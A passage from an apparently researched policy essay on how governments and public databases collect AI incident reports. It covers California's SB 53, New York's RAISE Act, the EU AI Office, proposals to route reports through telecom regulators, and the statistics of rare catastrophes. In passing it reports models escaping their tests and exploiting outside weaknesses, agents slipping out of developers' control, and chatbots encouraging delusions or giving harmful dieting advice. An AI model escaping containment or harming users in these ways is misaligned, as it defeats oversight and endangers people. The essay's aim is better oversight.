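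Reports from the public need different treatment. A complaint that a chatbot has encouraged a relative's delusions would not meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and an official looking for emergencies might reasonably set it aside. But a hundred such complaints about one product would be valuable evidence of harm spread across many people. Cal OES should therefore classify and count the complaints it does not act on, and pass the totals to an agency with expertise in health or consumer protection.

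Ziosi et al. describe California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. For a law meant to gather evidence, the narrow definition of an incident is a serious flaw, because it did not require anyone to tell the state even about the Hugging Face breach, which would have been some of the best evidence available.

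On 27 October 2026, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the results of SB 53 and questioned company executives about cases in which their companies had lost control of AI agents. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

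In November a state agency that had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and state authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

Shutdown authority would let officials act on a report while an incident was still under way. It could also make developers slower to file, since an early report might lead to a shutdown of their product. The legislature could reduce this risk by allowing shutdown orders only while a danger continues, and by treating developers more leniently if they have already contained the problem.

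### New York and the European Union

New York's new office has a stronger legal and financial position. It can issue rules as well as enforce the law, and developers fund it through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office will also assess large developers and publish yearly reports, according to Government Technology. An earlier version of the law would have given the state's attorney general access to developers' full safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says developers will now send their safety and security reports to the new office instead.

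The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the law gives a financial regulator authority over AI companies outside finance. The regulator knows how to supervise companies, but it will have to hire people who understand frontier models. The law is not yet in force, so nobody can judge how well the regulator uses the reports.

New York may also divide the work between two offices. In February 2026 the governor announced a separate office to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The following month she signed the amendment that assigned frontier developers' reports to the financial regulator, described in MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). If both offices open, they will need to agree on which one looks for patterns across the information they each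 hold.

The EU's AI Office has more experience, since OpenAI alone has sent it at least two reports. The office is part of the European Commission, which may use what it learns for enforcement as well as study. That could make other companies more careful about what they write.

Finding expert staff will be difficult everywhere. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at Cal OES. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Three people don't establish a trend, but regulators and the companies they oversee are recruiting from the same small group of experts.

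Most governments do not yet have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 percent) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Public databases as a partial substitute

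Until regulators have enough reports of their own, researchers depend largely on public collections. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found only two that tried to record all publicly known AI harms. The AI Incident Database had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents by September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, including controversies as well as incidents.

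Both databases relied on people to send in media reports, which editors then checked. Anyone can read the databases, and they include companies and harms that no reporting law covers. For example, an American eating disorders charity withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it reportedly gave harmful dieting advice. The incident might never have appeared in a regulator's files, because Tessa was not a frontier model and the harm was not catastrophic.

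But Tessa reached the news because a well-known charity had to take it down, and many diffuse harms never lead to a public event like that. Even for self-driving cars, which get plenty of coverage, Abraham and colleagues found almost no correlation between the news-based record and California's official collision reports.

The two databases also classify harm differently, which makes them hard to combine. Sidhu and colleagues add that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries. Schemes based on technology become outdated. One written before the design behind today's language models would now put most incidents under "other", but revising it would make old and new figures harder to compare.

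Dixon and Frase recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting under one national framework with a standard classification. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A common framework would let a regulator match a developer's report with a news story about the same event. The public databases would then be most useful as a check on the official record. An incident that appears in the news but not in that record suggests that a company failed to report it or that the law has a gap.

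### Sending reports to an existing regulator

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes that India add AI failures to its telecom rules and choose an existing government body to manage the reports. India has no general AI law, but it has more than a billion telecom subscribers, and its telecom companies increasingly use AI to run their networks.

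They argue that India's current laws cover cyberattacks and leaks of personal data but miss failures that don't involve a break-in. For example, an AI spam filter might block legitimate calls, or a traffic management system might slowly get worse as conditions change. The EU's definition would miss many of these too, because it requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

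A telecom regulator's main advantage is that it already understands the networks and knows which companies to call. It could also compare AI failures with ordinary outages to see whether automation was making service more or less reliable.

The proposed definition is too broad to use as a trigger for reporting. It covers any event in which an AI system leads to "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", with no minimum size, so a company could have to report every odd decision its network software makes. The telecom regulator could fix this by setting a minimum based on its usual measures, such as how many users lost calls and for how long. For a spam filter, it could count the legitimate calls blocked.

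The larger limitation is that each regulator would see only its own industry. Suppose the same model starts making errors in a telephone network, a hospital and a bank. Three regulators might each receive one minor report, and none would have reason to suspect the model. Agarwal and Nene's approach therefore works best if every regulator uses the same basic form, with fields for the model's name and version, and sends a copy of each report to one central office. That office could look for shared causes while the regulators dealt with the immediate problems.

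### Why a few catastrophic reports are not enough

Telecom's method of learning from outages depends on having many similar events. If cable cuts rise from 20 to 40 in a year, engineers can compare the cases, recommend a change and see whether the number falls. Two AI catastrophes may have almost nothing in common. For example, thieves might use a stolen model to attack a hospital, while another developer's agent escapes and causes a fatal accident, and averaging those two cases would be meaningless.

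Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a remedy worked. Suppose a regulator receives an average of four reports of catastrophic incidents a year, introduces a new safety rule and receives two the next year. If these incidents happen independently at a steady rate, there is a 24 percent chance of two or fewer even if the rule had no effect. With an average of 200 reports, a fall to 100 would almost never happen by chance. Having no reports isn't very reassuring either. If catastrophic incidents happen once a year on average, there is still a 5 percent chance of three years without one.

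A regulator can still learn a great deal from a single case by investigating it thoroughly. Dixon and Frase point to the investigation boards used in transport and recommend an independent one for AI. Investigators can establish that a failure is possible, which safeguards it got past and what warnings people missed. Other companies can also learn what to look for, as they did from the Hugging Face breach. But a regulator can't learn from one case how common a failure is or which cause deserves the most attention.

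AI regulators need reports on less serious events for that. The Governor of California's November announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. That is enough to start using a simple version of the telecom method. If developers had reported every case in the same format, officials could have counted how many involved unnecessary internet access, shared passwords or an alert that staff ignored. They could then have recommended a fix for the most common problem and checked whether companies that adopted it had fewer escapes.

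This method may work better for diffuse harm than for catastrophes, because diffuse harm happens so often. Suppose several developers use the same measure of how often their chatbots encourage delusions, and one company's rate halves after it changes its training. The regulator could ask that company what it changed, suggest that the others try it, and check their next figures to see whether it helped. Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, developers would not have to report any of this information, however many conversations went wrong.
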